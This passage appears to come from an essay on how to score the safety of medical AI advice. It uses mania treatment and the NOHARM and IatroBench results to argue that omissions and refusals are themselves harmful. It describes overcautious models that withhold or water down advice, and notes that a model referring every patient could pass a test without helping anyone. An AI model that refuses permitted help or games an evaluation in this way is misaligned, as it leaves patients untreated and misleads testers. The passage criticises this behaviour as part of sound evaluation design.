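The only model that fails is the one that would help most of the patients. Untreated mania also causes harm, so a model that always chooses the mildest drug is not safe. The NCC MERP index likewise classifies an error of omission as one that reaches the patient, in a note under category B.

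Outside psychiatry, Wu and colleagues used NOHARM to score an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every language model they evaluated did better.

*IatroBench (2026)* scores harm from bad advice and harm from omissions separately, with higher numbers for more harm. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for bad advice and 1.13 for omissions, while Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. A limit on harm from bad advice alone would favour GPT-5.2, even though Opus scored better on omissions. Llama 4 had by far the most omission harm of the six models, at 2.28, and nearly the most harm from bad advice, so caution does not explain every omission.

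The harm a refusal does depends on who receives it. The doctor on duty in the opening case can look up the treatment of mania and start quetiapine without the model, but a person at home with no psychiatrist might get no treatment at all. NOHARM's comparison with doing nothing fits the person at home much better, so a hospital could reasonably set a stricter limit on harmful advice than the developer of a public chatbot.

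A fairer limit would cover both kinds of error. For manic patients, a tester could require a model to almost never recommend an antidepressant, and to nearly always recommend an effective drug or promptly refer the patient to a clinician. The tester would need to count referrals separately, because a model that refers everyone would meet both requirements without helping anyone choose a drug.
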